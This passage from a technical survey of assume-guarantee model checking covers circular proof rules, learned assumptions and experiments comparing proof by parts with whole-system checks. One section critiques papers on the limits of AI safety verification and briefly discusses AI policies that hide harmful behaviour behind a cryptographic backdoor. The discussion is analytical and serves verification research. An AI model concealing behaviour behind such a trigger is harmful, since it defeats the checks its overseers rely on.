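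*An automata-theoretic approach to modular model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2000) classified the other combinations. The problem is PSPACE-complete if the assumption and the guarantee are both in ∀CTL, and EXPSPACE-complete if both are in ∀CTL*. With an LTL assumption, it is EXPSPACE-hard (at least as hard as anything in that class) even when the guarantee is one fixed ∀CTL formula, so the assumption alone can make the problem this hard. *Modular model checking* (1998) had already reduced the problem to ordinary model checking. In essence, the checker turns the assumption into a machine that has every behaviour the formula allows, and composes it with the component. Even a short formula may produce a machine too large to fit in memory.

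These results do not apply to every assume-guarantee proof. When the assumption and the guarantee are both in LTL, the checker only has to check that every component run satisfying the assumption also satisfies the guarantee, which removes one of the two exponentials. When the assumption is already a machine, as in the channel, there is no formula to translate.

### Worst cases and real systems

EXPSPACE-completeness is a worst-case result. It means that every algorithm needs exponential memory for some components and assumptions, but those may never arise in practice. Ordinary model checking of LTL formulas is PSPACE-complete, and engineers still use it, partly because the formulas they write tend to be short.

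The theorems also depend on how input size is measured. The number of queries L* needs is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states can be exponential in the length of a circuit's description. Gupta and colleagues add that when the components are described by circuits, answering a single membership query is NP-complete and testing a conjecture is PSPACE-complete. A polynomial method can therefore be unusable, while an exponential search such as theirs can work well if the assumption it needs to find has three states.

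The lower bound for the stored word applies to one pair of components and one property, regardless of the search method. Such a bound is better evidence than the complexity class of the general problem about whether a proof by parts will work for a particular system.

### Two claims of general limits

Two recent papers claim that verifying AI systems has limits that no method can overcome. If they were right, the way a verifier divided the system would matter little.

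In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) encodes a single decision of an AI system as a string *x* containing the input, the output and the policy that the output must satisfy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, so a long random string has high complexity. Hasan assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed fraction of the strings of that length comply with their policies. This implies that there are compliant strings of arbitrarily high complexity.

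The theorem then applies to any sound formal system whose proofs a program can list. For every large enough *n*, the system cannot prove the statement "*x* complies and K(x) > n" for any *x*. If it could do so for arbitrarily large *n*, a program could list proofs until it found one for a given *n*, then print the *x* in it. The program needs only a fixed number of bits plus roughly log *n* bits to specify *n*, so for large *n*, K(x) would be much smaller than *n*, which contradicts the proved statement.

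Hasan's argument is valid and follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 proof that a formal system cannot prove strings to be complex beyond some limit. But the part that cannot be proved is K(x) > n, the claim that the string x has complexity above n. The argument never uses the meaning of compliance and would work just as well if every string complied. It therefore does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity, which would require compliance by itself to be unprovable. A verifier can confirm that a car kept its minimum stopping distance by calculating the distance from the recorded positions and speeds, without proving that the record is incompressible. Hasan's proposed remedy, attaching a proof to each decision, also relies on one fixed program being able to check those proofs. The theorem is about single decisions and does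 not involve interacting components, so it has no bearing on the size of assumptions or the work needed to find and check them.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives five mathematical arguments that machine learning cannot produce reliably safe AI. One is that deciding whether a policy (a function from inputs to outputs) is safe on every input is coNP-complete. coNP is the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof, in this case a single harmful input. Yao shows how to turn any logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is always true, so a fast safety check could also quickly test whether a given formula is always true. The result assumes that the system can implement any yes-or-no function on a finite set of inputs, and that "safe" means safe on every input.

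The conclusion is plausible under these assumptions, but coNP lies inside PSPACE, so the problem is no harder than the model-checking problems above. It essentially amounts to checking whether a formula has no satisfying assignment. SAT solvers can often do this for large formulas, although they fail on some instances.

Yao replies that worst-case analysis is appropriate for advanced AI because a capable system will seek out the edge cases. This is a good reason for a developer to check a policy on every input before deploying it. But that policy may not be one of the hard ones to check, and the developer might be able to choose an easy one. Yao's better argument is that a policy can hide harmful behaviour behind a cryptographic key, which makes finding that behaviour as hard as breaking the cryptography. This matters in practice only if somebody plants such a backdoor or training produces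 one.

The theorem does not support Yao's further claim that the barrier remains when society tolerates a small rate of error. It covers only error rates below the smallest non-zero rate that a policy could have, and a policy below that rate makes no errors. If inputs are 100 bits long and all count equally, the smallest non-zero rate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Yao expects society to demand a rate of 10⁻⁹, which is far higher, so the theorem does not apply.

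Like Hasan's theorem, this one treats the system as one policy and does not involve composition. If the computation needed for a check doubles with every bit of input, the result is even a reason to divide the system, since two 20-bit checks take far less computation than one 40-bit check, provided that a small assumption connects the two components.

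## Components that depend on each other

The basic rule relies on a component, M₂, that satisfies the assumption whatever M₁ does. In many systems neither component is like that. A sender may follow a protocol only while the receiver follows it, and the receiver only while the sender does. The natural approach is to prove each component correct on the assumption that the other one is:

1. ⟨P₂⟩ M₁ ⟨P₁⟩
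2. ⟨P₁⟩ M₂ ⟨P₂⟩

and to conclude that M₁ ‖ M₂ satisfies both P₁ and P₂. This reasoning is circular. Sometimes the conclusion is true and sometimes it is false.

### Two processes that copy each other

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows the difference with two tiny processes. One controls a variable *c* and the other controls a variable *d*, and each repeatedly sets its own variable to the current value of the other's. Both variables start at 0.

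Let P₁ be "*c* is always 0" and P₂ be "*d* is always 0". Each process satisfies its property if the other does, since copying a 0 gives a 0. The conclusion is also true, because both variables stay at 0 forever.

Now let P₁ be "*c* eventually equals 1" and P₂ be "*d* eventually equals 1". Each process again satisfies its property if the other does, because each keeps copying the other's variable and will eventually copy the 1, provided the 1 lasts long enough. But neither process ever produces a 1, so both variables stay at 0 and both properties are false.

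The proof of "always 0" avoids circularity because it follows the order of events in time. If either variable ever left 0, there would be a first step at which this happened. *c* cannot have changed at that step, because its process copied *d*, which was still 0 just before. The same argument covers *d*. This induction over time steps works for safety properties because a run violates them at a definite step. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, which requires something to happen but sets no deadline. Violations of liveness properties, which Abadi and Lamport call "sins of omission", have no such step. A run violates "eventually 1" only by never reaching 1, so there is no first violation for the induction to rule out.

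The induction also needs stronger premises than "if *d* is always 0, then *c* is always 0" and the same with *c* and *d* swapped. A run in which *c* becomes 1 at one step and *d* becomes 1 at the next satisfies both statements, because neither variable is always 0. Abadi and Lamport had used this wording in earlier work and replaced it with a stronger one, in which a component must keep its guarantee at least one step longer than its surroundings keep the assumption. The run then violates the specification of *c*, which changed while *d* was still 0.

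Verification researchers write q ▷ p for "p holds at each step if q held at all earlier steps". The following circular rule is sound when p₁ and p₂ are statements about a single moment, such as "*c* is 0". If M₁ satisfies p₂ ▷ p₁ and M₂ satisfies p₁ ▷ p₂, then both statements always hold in the composition of M₁ and M₂.

### A correct system that the rule rejects

Amla, Emerson and colleagues (2003) observe that restrictions that keep circular rules sound usually also make them incomplete. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, give an example with two programs that pass four tokens between them. Each program starts with one token in its left hand and one in its right. At each step, each program moves its left-hand token to its right hand and receives the other program's right-hand token in its left hand.

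The property is that both left hands always hold a token. This is true, but the rule cannot prove it, because M₁'s left hand receives whatever M₂'s right hand held, and assuming that both left hands have been full so far does not rule out empty right hands. The proof succeeds once the verifier also claims that both right hands are always full, since every hand then receives its next token from a hand known to be full.

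### Maier's theorem

One might hope for a cleverer rule that does not need the extra claim. Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, proved that there is none. He treats systems and properties alike as sets of behaviours. Composing two systems intersects their sets, and a system satisfies a property if its set lies inside the property's set. A rule has premises, a conclusion, and possibly a side condition, which is a further check that the verifier must make before drawing the conclusion. His definitions are:

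- A rule is circular if its premises alone do not imply its conclusion, so that it needs a side condition.
- It is sound if the conclusion holds whenever the premises and the side condition do.
- It is complete if the side condition holds whenever the premises and the conclusion do, so that the side condition never blocks a valid inference.
- It is compositional if no premise involves M₁ ‖ M₂, and the side condition combines a finite number of checks that each examine only one of the two components.

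The theorem is that no circular rule is sound, complete and compositional, as long as the behaviours can involve at least two different actions.

The proof uses a family of systems S₀, S₁, S₂, and so on. Sᵢ can perform the action *a* any number of times, and after exactly *i* of them it can switch to performing *b*. If S₃ runs with S₄, *b* never occurs, because the two would have to switch at the same point. If S₃ runs with another copy of S₃, *b* can occur. If P₁ and P₂ are both "*b* never occurs", both premises are trivially true for every pair, so only the side condition can distinguish the pairs that can perform *b* from those that can't. To be sound, the rule must reject Sᵢ paired with itself, and to be complete, it must accept every pair of different systems.

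Suppose the side condition makes three yes-or-no checks on M₁. These checks have only eight possible patterns of answers, so among nine of these systems at least two, say S₃ and S₇, give the same pattern. With S₇ as M₂, the side condition must accept S₃ as M₁ and reject S₇ as M₁, but its checks give the same answers for both. With more checks, the same argument works on a larger family of systems. The stored word led to the same kind of contradiction, because an assumption with too few states had to treat two different words the same.

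The rule with ▷ stays sound by rejecting all these pairs. S₃ can perform *b* after three *a*'s with no earlier *b*, so it fails its premise whatever its partner is.

### What completeness costs

Maier's definition of completeness fixes the statements in the rule in advance. The usual definition is weaker and requires only that the verifier can find some assumptions that prove each true conclusion. Maier calls this backward completeness, and his theorem implies that a sound, compositional circular rule can have it only with auxiliary assertions, statements that appear in the premises but not in the conclusion. For S₃ and S₄, two suitable assertions are "*b* begins only after an odd number of *a*'s" and "*b* begins only after an even number". Each is true of one system by itself, and together they exclude *b*. To find them, however, somebody had to notice that odd and even were the right distinction.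 Maier describes this as a tradeoff in which the system is simpler but the proof is harder to find.

The claim about the right hands is an auxiliary assertion too, and Namjoshi and Trefler built a sound and complete rule around such claims. For each component, the verifier chooses an assertion hᵢ in addition to the property gᵢ. The premise for M₁ is

(h₂ ∧ g₂) ▷ ((h₂ ⇒ g₁) ∧ h₁)

and the premise for M₂ is its mirror image. In words, if h₂ and g₂ have held at every earlier step, then h₁ must hold now, and g₁ must hold now if h₂ does. Namjoshi and Trefler extend the rule to *n* components. They also prove that the assertions only ever need to mention the variables at the interface. However, the assertion that their completeness proof supplies describes everything the component can do there, so in the worst case it is as complex as the component's own visible behaviour. The basic rule is complete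 for much the same reason, since M₂ can always serve as its own assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues (2008) also have a sound and complete rule for *n* components that they call circular:

⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩, ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨A₁⟩, … , ⟨Aₙ⟩ Mₙ ⟨Aₙ₋₁⟩, ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨Aₙ⟩

M₁ appears at both ends, but it satisfies Aₙ unconditionally, so Mₙ satisfies Aₙ₋₁, and so on back to P. The premises imply the conclusion without any side condition, so the rule is not circular in Maier's sense and his theorem does not apply to it. The assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are also auxiliary assertions, and someone has to find them.

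Circular rules do not prove more than the basic rule. Namjoshi and Trefler show how to convert any proof by their rule into a non-circular proof, and back again. In the non-circular proof, a single assumption must state that M₁ behaves properly for as long as M₂ has, so it involves the promises of both components. A circular proof can keep the two descriptions separate, so any advantage it has comes from smaller descriptions.

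### Finding the assumptions automatically

Abd Elkader (2016), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, wrote what he believes is the first program to find the assumptions for a circular rule without human help. Orna Grumberg and Sharon Shoham supervised the work, and Corina Păsăreanu supplied examples and code. The rule uses one assumption about each component:

1. M₁ satisfies g₂ ▷ g₁.
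2. M₂ satisfies g₁ ▷ g₂.
3. g₁ ‖ g₂ satisfies P.

Here A ▷ B means that whenever a trace without its last action satisfies A, the whole trace satisfies B. The rule is complete because M₁ and M₂, restricted to the relevant actions, can serve as g₁ and g₂.

In the circular rule, g₂ only has to allow what M₂ does while M₁ keeps to g₁, not everything M₂ can do alone. The variant of Output that accepts several sends in a row broke the channel's two-state assumption. With Input itself as g₁, that assumption works again as g₂, because it no longer has to cover what Output does after a double send.

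The search borrows an idea from Gupta and colleagues, who used a SAT solver to find the smallest machine consistent with the counterexamples so far. Here the solver looks for the pair of machines with the fewest total states, and one counterexample can constrain both. For example, if M₁ can perform a sequence σ and then an action *x*, and g₂ allows σ but g₁ does not allow σ followed by *x*, then either g₂ must exclude σ or g₁ must allow the longer sequence. The solver chooses which.

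Abd Elkader compared the program with the L* method, which uses the basic rule, on 14 versions of four systems, with a limit of 1,800 seconds each. These are the largest versions:

| System | States of M₁ and M₂ | Circular: g₁ and g₂ | Circular: seconds | L*: assumption | L*: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 117,649 and 3,447 | 3 and 3 | 309 | over 207 | out of time |
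| Chiron user interface, 5 event handlers | 1,905 and 129,228 | 2 and 2 | 34 | 122 | 33 |
| Server, 9 clients | 19,683 and 100 | 10 and 2 | 250 | 2,816 | 725 |
| NASA rover, 4 users | 10,625 and 129 | 9 and 2 | 1,221 | over 1,210 | out of time |

The circular method produced smaller assumptions than L* in all 14 cases. It was faster in ten, including four in which L* ran out of time, and L* was slightly faster in three. Smaller assumptions did not always reduce the number of states searched. For Chiron with five event handlers, the circular method's largest check covered 258,456 states, against 138,537 for L*, because one premise still requires a pass through all of M₂.

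The methods differ in both their rules and how they search for assumptions, so the comparison reflects both. In the server example, L* learned a 2,816-state assumption about a server with only 100 states. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a smaller alphabet and got a three-state assumption for two clients under the basic rule. With that alphabet, nine clients should take ten states, the same size as the larger circular assumption. Most of the gap in this example therefore probably comes from the search, not the rule.

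Circular reasoning also does not help when one component relies on most of the other's state. Abd Elkader proves that in any successful circular proof, g₂ must allow everything M₂ does in the composition, and M₁ must satisfy P when composed with g₂. The basic rule imposes the same two requirements in the stored-word example, so g₂ still needs at least 2ᵇ states.

How a verifier models the components affects how complicated the assume-guarantee rules have to be. Siirtola, Tripakis and Heljanko (2015), in *When Do We (Not) Need Complex Assume-Guarantee Rules?*, compared labelled transition systems with interface automata, which distinguish the inputs a component receives from the outputs it produces. For labelled transition systems, some rules are unsound, and a simple rule that compares each component with its own specification cannot replace all the sound ones. For interface automata, every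 rule is sound and a simple rule of this kind can replace them all. They suggest that circular reasoning is built into interface automata. A likely reason is that such a model already states which inputs its surroundings may send, so the specification includes the assumption, which someone still has to write.

### Circular proofs in chip design

Chip designers use this kind of reasoning routinely. Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, who work with commercial model checkers, write in *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice* (2015) that it is often necessary for satisfactory results at practical design sizes, because checking an entire chip at once is impractical. The rule they know to be sound for liveness properties, by Kenneth McMillan, requires the user to order the properties, and a property may rely on another at the same step only if the other comes earlier in the order. This order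 is hard to maintain when there are many properties, so engineers often have the tool check each module's properties while assuming that its neighbours' properties hold at all times. This shortcut is unsound for liveness properties and can fail for safety properties too.

One failure occurs when two signals depend on each other within a single clock cycle. Suppose module A should keep signal *f* on, and module B copies *f* to signal *g* without delay. B's properties are that *g* is on, and that *g* is off whenever *f* is off. If the tool assumes both, it can prove that *f* is on, whatever A does. It then assumes that *f* is on to prove B's properties. Each proof relies on the other in the same cycle, so the induction has no earlier step to start from. Agarwal and colleagues found that tools warn about such loops in the wiring, but not about those that arise through the properties.

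Verification can also fail when a tool, as a convenience, discards any run that cannot continue without breaking an assumption. In one example, module A sends packets to module B, which stores up to eight, and a four-bit counter tracks how many are there. A must not overfill the store, and B must not report removing a packet when there is none. If B does this when the counter is at 0, the counter wraps round to 15, which violates the assumption that A never overfills the store. The tool therefore discards every run that shows B's fault and reports that B is correct. A guarantee has to hold one step longer than its assumption, and discarding these runs removes that step. Agarwal and colleagues fix the problem by rewriting A's property as "A does not send when the counter is at 8", which a counter at 15 does not violate.

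Their most serious example is a deadlock between two devices that communicate over AXI4, a widely used on-chip standard from ARM. One device sends read and write requests and the other answers them. To save space, each device keeps both kinds of answer in a single queue with two places. The answering device sends the first part of a read answer and then a write answer, which fill the requester's queue. It has a second write answer to send next, followed by the last part of the read answer. The requester will not accept the second write answer until it has the rest of the read answer, but the other device cannot send the rest until the requester accepts that write answer.

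The properties were that the requester eventually accepts each write answer, and that the answering device eventually finishes each read answer it has begun. Checking the two devices together shows that both properties fail. But when Agarwal and colleagues checked each device separately, assuming the other's property, both checks passed. This is a hardware version of the "eventually 1" example. McMillan's rule avoided this false result because the checks it required failed.

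They also replaced each "eventually" with a deadline, which turns the liveness properties into safety properties that a run violates at a definite step. With a deadline of eight cycles for the requester, the separate checks gave these results:

| Deadline for the answering device | Requester | Answering device |
|---|---|---|
| 9 cycles or fewer | pass | fail |
| 10 or 11 cycles | fail | fail |
| 12 cycles or more | fail | pass |

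The requester can meet its deadline only if the other device responds within nine cycles, and the other device needs at least twelve. Other deadlines for the requester gave similar results, so at least one check always fails, which reveals the deadlock. However, the engineers must choose the deadlines, and one that is too short will make correct designs fail.

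## Experiments comparing proof by parts with whole-system checking

The memory-cell example showed that a proof by parts can take a thousandth of the work of a whole-system check, or slightly more work than the whole-system check. Experiments can show which outcome is more common in models that people build. Jamieson Cobleigh, one of the researchers who introduced the L* method, tested this systematically with George Avrunin and Lori Clarke. In *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), they took a set of systems and properties and tried every way of dividing each system into two components.

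### Trying every two-way split

The experiments used two verifiers, LTSA, which checks labelled transition systems, and FLAVERS, which applies flow analysis to concurrent programs. A learning algorithm produced the assumptions, so the results did not depend on anyone's skill at writing them. The experiments tested how far proof by parts and whole-system checking would scale by adding copies of a repeated task to each system.

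Splitting the system made it possible to verify larger sizes than whole-system checking could handle in only a few cases, and then only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke called the results discouraging. In an earlier version from 2006, they went further, writing that the finding, although preliminary, "raises doubts about the usefulness" of the method. Cobleigh's doctoral thesis, *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning*, draws the same conclusion from the same kind of study.

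The study's design favoured splitting. One of the test systems, a user interface called Chiron, has eight modules (separate processes in the model) in its smallest version. Eight modules can form two components in 2⁸ − 2 = 254 ways, counting the choice of which component is M₁. An engineer would pick one or two of these by judgement, but Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke tried them all. Their result is therefore close to the best that two-way splits can do with learned assumptions. It may not be quite the best at large sizes, because they extended the best split of a small version to larger ones, where another split might do better.

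Păsăreanu and colleagues summarise the 2006 experiments, which covered four properties of a self-service gas station and nine of Chiron, more favourably. They report that for most of these properties, learning did better than whole-system checking and the assumption had a single state. Both descriptions can be true. A one-state assumption only rules out certain actions, so it adds almost nothing to the check of premise 1. But premise 2 still requires a search of all of M₂, which may contain most of the system in a two-way split. In that case, the split uses less memory at a given system size but does not make much larger systems checkable.

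### Choosing the actions automatically

Păsăreanu and colleagues, a group that included Cobleigh, published their own experiments in the same year. They had improved the method by shrinking the interface alphabet. Somebody had found the smaller alphabet for the client-server example by inspecting the model. Alphabet refinement automates that step:

1. Start with only the interface actions that the property mentions.
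2. Use L* to learn an assumption over this alphabet. If both premises hold, the proof is complete, because the rule is sound for any assumption.
3. If L* reports a violation, take the run of M₂ that caused it and replay it against M₁ with all the interface actions included. If M₁ still violates the property, the fault is real.
4. Otherwise, the violation was spurious. Compare the run of M₂ with the run that violated the property, add some of the actions on which they differ, and go back to step 2.

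Every round adds at least one action, so the process ends, at worst with the full alphabet.

In the client-server example, leaving client 2's cancellation out of an alphabet of grants and cancellations makes both clients appear to hold the resource at once. The server's run and the violating run differ only in that cancellation, so adding every action on which they differ fixes the alphabet in one round.

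Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried two heuristics that are more cautious. They compare the runs position by position, one from the front and one from the back, and add only the first pair of actions that differ. In this example both would add requests first, which doesn't help. But in the experiments, comparing from the back did slightly better than the alternatives, so they used it for most of their tests.

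They ran four models on a desktop computer with limits of 30 minutes and 1 GB of memory per run. The most favourable results came from an arbiter in the flight software of NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. Several users compete for resources that the arbiter manages, and the property is that the rover never communicates and drives at the same time. These are the results under the recursive rule, which separates one module at a time:

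| Users | Assumption, full alphabet | Assumption, refined alphabet | Proof by parts, refined | Whole-system check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 states | 6 states | 1.2 MB, 1.6 s | 1.0 MB, 0.02 s |
| 3 | 501, out of time | 8 states | 3.5 MB, 4.8 s | 4.1 MB, 0.1 s |
| 4 | 273, out of time | 10 states | 9.6 MB, 14 s | 14.3 MB, 1.5 s |
| 5 | 200, out of time | 12 states | 19.0 MB, 35 s | 14.2 MB, 28 s |
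| 6 | 162, out of time | 14 states | 47.1 MB, 92 s | out of memory after 600 s |

With the full alphabet, the assumption had 40 states for two users and had reached 501 for three when the time ran out. The numbers fall after that because they are the largest sizes L* had reached when it was stopped, and it gets less far on larger systems. With alphabet refinement, each extra user added only two states, and the proof for six users finished in a minute and a half, while whole-system checking ran out of memory.

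This is the clearest success in the experiments, and the only one of its kind. Păsăreanu and colleagues compared the recursive rule with whole-system checking in 16 combinations of model, property and size. Without refinement, learning finished in one of them. With refinement it finished in 13, and whole-system checking finished in 15 and was faster in all 15. The proof by parts used less memory in seven. (The whole-system memory figure for five users is odd, since it is slightly lower than for four users although the check took 19 times as long. If it is a misprint, the count should probably be eight.)

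The trend favours the proof by parts. For two users, the proof by parts took 67 times as long as the whole-system check, for four users nine times as long, and for five users 1.3 times as long. From four to five users, the time for the whole-system check grew 19-fold, while the time for the proof by parts grew less than threefold.

These rates also help explain the phrase "a few sizes larger". If each new user multiplies the resources needed by 19, a method that needs 100 times less can handle only one more user, and a method that needs 10,000 times less can handle three more. The proof by parts does better because it lowers the growth rate itself. Its time and memory still grow exponentially, by factors of about 2.6 and 2.5 per user, although its assumptions grow by only two states per user. At those rates, it would reach both limits soon after nine users, four more than the whole-system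 check managed. This is an extrapolation from five data points, but it suggests that even in the best case in these experiments, splitting the proof extends verification by only a few sizes.

### Where to cut

The Chiron experiments went worse. Chiron has two to five event handlers and six other modules, including a dispatcher that notifies the handlers of events. Property 1 requires the dispatcher to notify the handlers of one event before it receives the next. Property 2 requires it to notify them of an event only after it has received that event.

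Păsăreanu and colleagues split Chiron into two components, one containing the two modules that dispatch events and the other containing everything else. For property 1, the learned assumptions had 9, 21, 39 and 111 states as the number of handlers rose from two to five. Alphabet refinement saved one state each time but made the runs slower, because learning restarts whenever the alphabet changes. With four handlers, the time rose from 28 seconds to 154. With five, the refined run ran out of memory at 110 states, while the unrefined run finished in ten minutes using 569 MB. Checking the whole system took 1.2 seconds and 13 MB.

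These properties are not typical. Păsăreanu and colleagues picked them from the 13 in the 2006 experiments as a hard test, because learning had done badly on them. Most of the others needed assumptions with only one state.

The recursive rule changed the results completely, as the largest versions of each model that they ran both ways show:

| Model and property | Two components, refined | One module at a time, refined | Whole-system check |
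|---|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 248 MB, 184 s | 5 MB, 47 s | 6 MB, 0.8 s |
| Chiron, property 1, 5 handlers | out of memory | 8 MB, 7 s | 13 MB, 1.2 s |
| Chiron, property 2, 5 handlers | 164 MB, 18 s | out of time | 16 MB, 1.5 s |
| Rover arbiter, 4 users | 514 MB, 1,194 s | 10 MB, 14 s | 14 MB, 1.5 s |

For property 1, the assumption had only four states under the recursive rule, whatever the number of handlers. For property 2, the assumption needed only three states when the system was split into two components, but the recursive rule timed out with three or more handlers. The same model and learning algorithm can therefore produce a tiny assumption or time out, depending on how the verifier divides the system.

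A component can have more states than the system it belongs to, which Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou name as a weakness of two-way splits in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*. Suppose a scheduler makes ten modules of ten states each take turns, so that one finishes its cycle before another starts. The whole system has 91 reachable states: one in which every module is at rest, and nine for each module that might be running. If the ten modules form M₂ and the scheduler is M₁, premise 2 examines M₂ without the scheduler, so the checker has to search all ten billion combinations. The recursive rule avoids this because each of its checks involves a single module and at most two assumptions. However, one of those assumptions may have to describe the scheduler's effect in detail.

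Cutting the system into components of similar size does not necessarily avoid the problem. Bobaru and colleagues generated all the two-way splits and kept the most even one. For Chiron with two handlers, this made both components larger. They had 906 and 924 states, compared with 237 (including the property) and 102 in the earlier split. On the property whose assumptions had grown from 9 to 111 states, the even split increased the two-handler assumption from 9 states to 140 and the time from 1.7 seconds to 396.

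Part of that increase comes from L*. Bobaru and colleagues tested a different way of finding assumptions, which starts with a single state that allows everything M₂ might do at the interface. Premise 2 then holds by construction. If premise 1 fails because of a run that M₂ cannot perform, the method splits a state to exclude that run and tries again. For the channel, one split is enough. Separating Output's middle state, where it is ready to produce an output, from the other two gives a correct two-state assumption without any membership queries.

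On the even split of Chiron, Bobaru and colleagues' method needed an assumption of 41 states and took five seconds, while L* needed 140 states and 396 seconds. The method's assumption for the earlier split had only 10 states, so its size still depended on how the system was divided. Across all the even splits, the method was faster than L* in 14 of 21 cases. On the earlier splits, it ran out of time for Chiron with five handlers, while L* finished. The paper compares the two methods only with each other, not with whole-system checking. Bobaru and colleagues call scaling better than whole-system checking "the ultimate test of any compositional technique", but they left that test for a planned extension to the recursive rule.

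For Chiron's property 2, where the recursive rule failed, a different proof rule succeeded. Păsăreanu and colleagues call it symmetric because it treats all components alike. Each component Mᵢ gets its own assumption Aᵢ, under which it satisfies P:

⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩, ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨P⟩, … , ⟨Aₙ⟩ Mₙ ⟨P⟩

A final premise requires that the assumptions never all exclude the same violation of P. If the system could violate P, every component would take part in the violating run, so every assumption would have to exclude it, which this premise rules out. With refinement, this rule proved property 2 for two to five handlers, using assumptions of 8, 16, 32 and 64 states. The proof for five handlers took 58 seconds, well within the limit, but the assumption doubled in size with each added handler. For the gas station with four customers, the check with this rule timed out, while the recursive rule needed 25 states.

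### Why the two studies read differently

Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke call their results discouraging, while Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude that learning assumptions can be "significantly more scalable than non-compositional verification". Cobleigh co-authored both papers, and the data in the two papers agree more closely than their conclusions do.

The two studies differ mainly in what they tested. *Breaking up is hard to do* covers two-way splits, and the experiments in its 2006 version used the basic rule without alphabet refinement. Păsăreanu and colleagues got the same discouraging result when they split their systems in two. Every two-way proof took longer than the whole-system check for the same model, property and size, and none reached a size that the whole-system check could not. Their optimism comes from their results with the recursive rule and alphabet refinement, a combination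 the other study did not evaluate.

Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke counted the system sizes each approach could handle, whereas Păsăreanu and colleagues put more weight on how memory and time grew. By the first measure, the results from Păsăreanu and colleagues contain one win for proof by parts, on the arbiter with six users, and three losses, on Chiron's property 2 with three, four and five handlers. By the second, proof by parts looks promising on the arbiter, the gas station and Chiron's property 1, because the gap in memory or time narrows as the systems grow. It is reasonable to consider growth rates if the aim is to verify much larger systems, but models with two to six repeated modules are a weak basis for predicting what happens with fifty.

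Păsăreanu and colleagues chose hard properties for Chiron and the gas station, so the choice of properties does not explain the optimistic results. However, they helped the recursive rule by searching offline for the best order of the modules, and the running times apparently leave out this search. A user who had to find the order would need time for the search as well.

Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that cutting a system in two and learning an assumption over the full interface rarely beats checking the whole system. The evidence for the improved method is weaker because it comes mostly from one model. That model is also close to ideal for the method, with many similar users, one arbiter, and a property about a few actions.

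### Abstractions written by hand

All these experiments used a program to find the assumption. Ten years earlier, in *You Assume, We Guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani had written the assumptions themselves and verified two designs that were too large for their whole-system check. They found that splitting alone did not help, and that success depended on "the construction of suitable abstraction modules", which describe what a part of the design does for the others but not how it does it.

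One example is a small processor that handles each instruction in three stages, fetching the operands, performing the operation, and writing the result to a register. The specification is a simpler machine that does all of this in one step. The proof has to show that the simpler machine could produce every sequence of outputs that the processor produces. This is difficult because an instruction may need a result that an earlier one has computed but not yet written, which forwarding logic in the processor fetches from wherever it currently is.

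They first tried to prove only that the output is correct, using as few parts of the processor as possible. The output depends on the registers, so they added the register file. The check failed because nothing constrained what went into the registers, so they added the second stage. Its inputs were also unconstrained, and they kept adding parts until the check passed. By then the check included the entire processor, so splitting the proof had saved nothing.

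They then wrote three short descriptions:

- The first operand, whenever the processor accepts an instruction, is the value that the specification's own register file holds for it.
- The second operand satisfies the same condition.
- The processor's register file always equals the specification's register file as it was two steps earlier.

These descriptions split the proof into smaller checks. The check of the output could use the description of the register file in place of the logic that fetches operands and writes results. The check of the first operand relied on the descriptions of the second operand and the register file, and the check of the register file relied on the descriptions of both operands. This reasoning is circular, but it is of a kind that is sound for safety properties.

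The descriptions are short because they omit details. For example, the operand descriptions allow any value when the processor does not accept an instruction, although the real circuit always produces a particular one. They also refer to the specification's register file, which already holds the relevant values. An assumption learned by L* has no such file to refer to, so, like the assumption about the stored word, it would need separate states for the different values the registers can hold.

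Whoever wrote these descriptions had to know what the forwarding logic was for. The specification's register file is also hidden, so the checker cannot compare it with the processor directly. Henzinger and colleagues had to add a witness by hand, which is a module that computes the hidden contents alongside the processor. The description of the register file introduced another hidden variable, the delayed copy, which needed its own witness. Witnesses can be large enough to need abstractions themselves, so the work may alternate between writing witnesses and writing abstractions.

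They applied the method to a sliding-window protocol, which controls how many messages a sender may have unacknowledged, and to Tomasulo's algorithm, which lets a processor execute instructions out of order. They measured size in latches, each of which stores one bit:

| Design | Whole system | Largest check in the proof by parts |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window protocol, window of 12 | 110 latches, failed | 75 latches |
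| Tomasulo's algorithm, 4 registers and 4 reservation stations | 67 latches, failed | 35 latches |

The protocol's whole state space has up to 2¹¹⁰ states, while the largest check in the proof by parts has up to 2⁷⁵, about 34 billion times fewer. For Tomasulo's algorithm, the factor is about four billion. These factors compare upper bounds, not the numbers of states reached, but the whole-system checks failed and all the smaller ones succeeded.

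The method worked in both case studies, but its developers chose them, and the paper does not report how long the descriptions took to write. Henzinger and colleagues say that applying such techniques systematically to nontrivial designs "remains somewhat of a black art". They also suggest that the gap between a design and its specification is a better measure of difficulty than the design's size. If the two were identical, a verifier should be able to prove them equivalent however large they were. Each abstraction they wrote was a step between the design and the specification, and designers can narrow the gap by giving the two a similar structure from the start.

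## Model detail against the cost of checking

The descriptions that Henzinger and colleagues wrote for their processor were short because they left out detail, as every model does to some degree. A checker proves things about a model, and whether they also hold for the machine depends on the model's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the system and the environment it describes. Extra detail tends to raise fidelity, but it also adds states, so verifiers simplify. Only some simplifications keep a proof valid for the real system.

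### Adding behaviours and leaving them out

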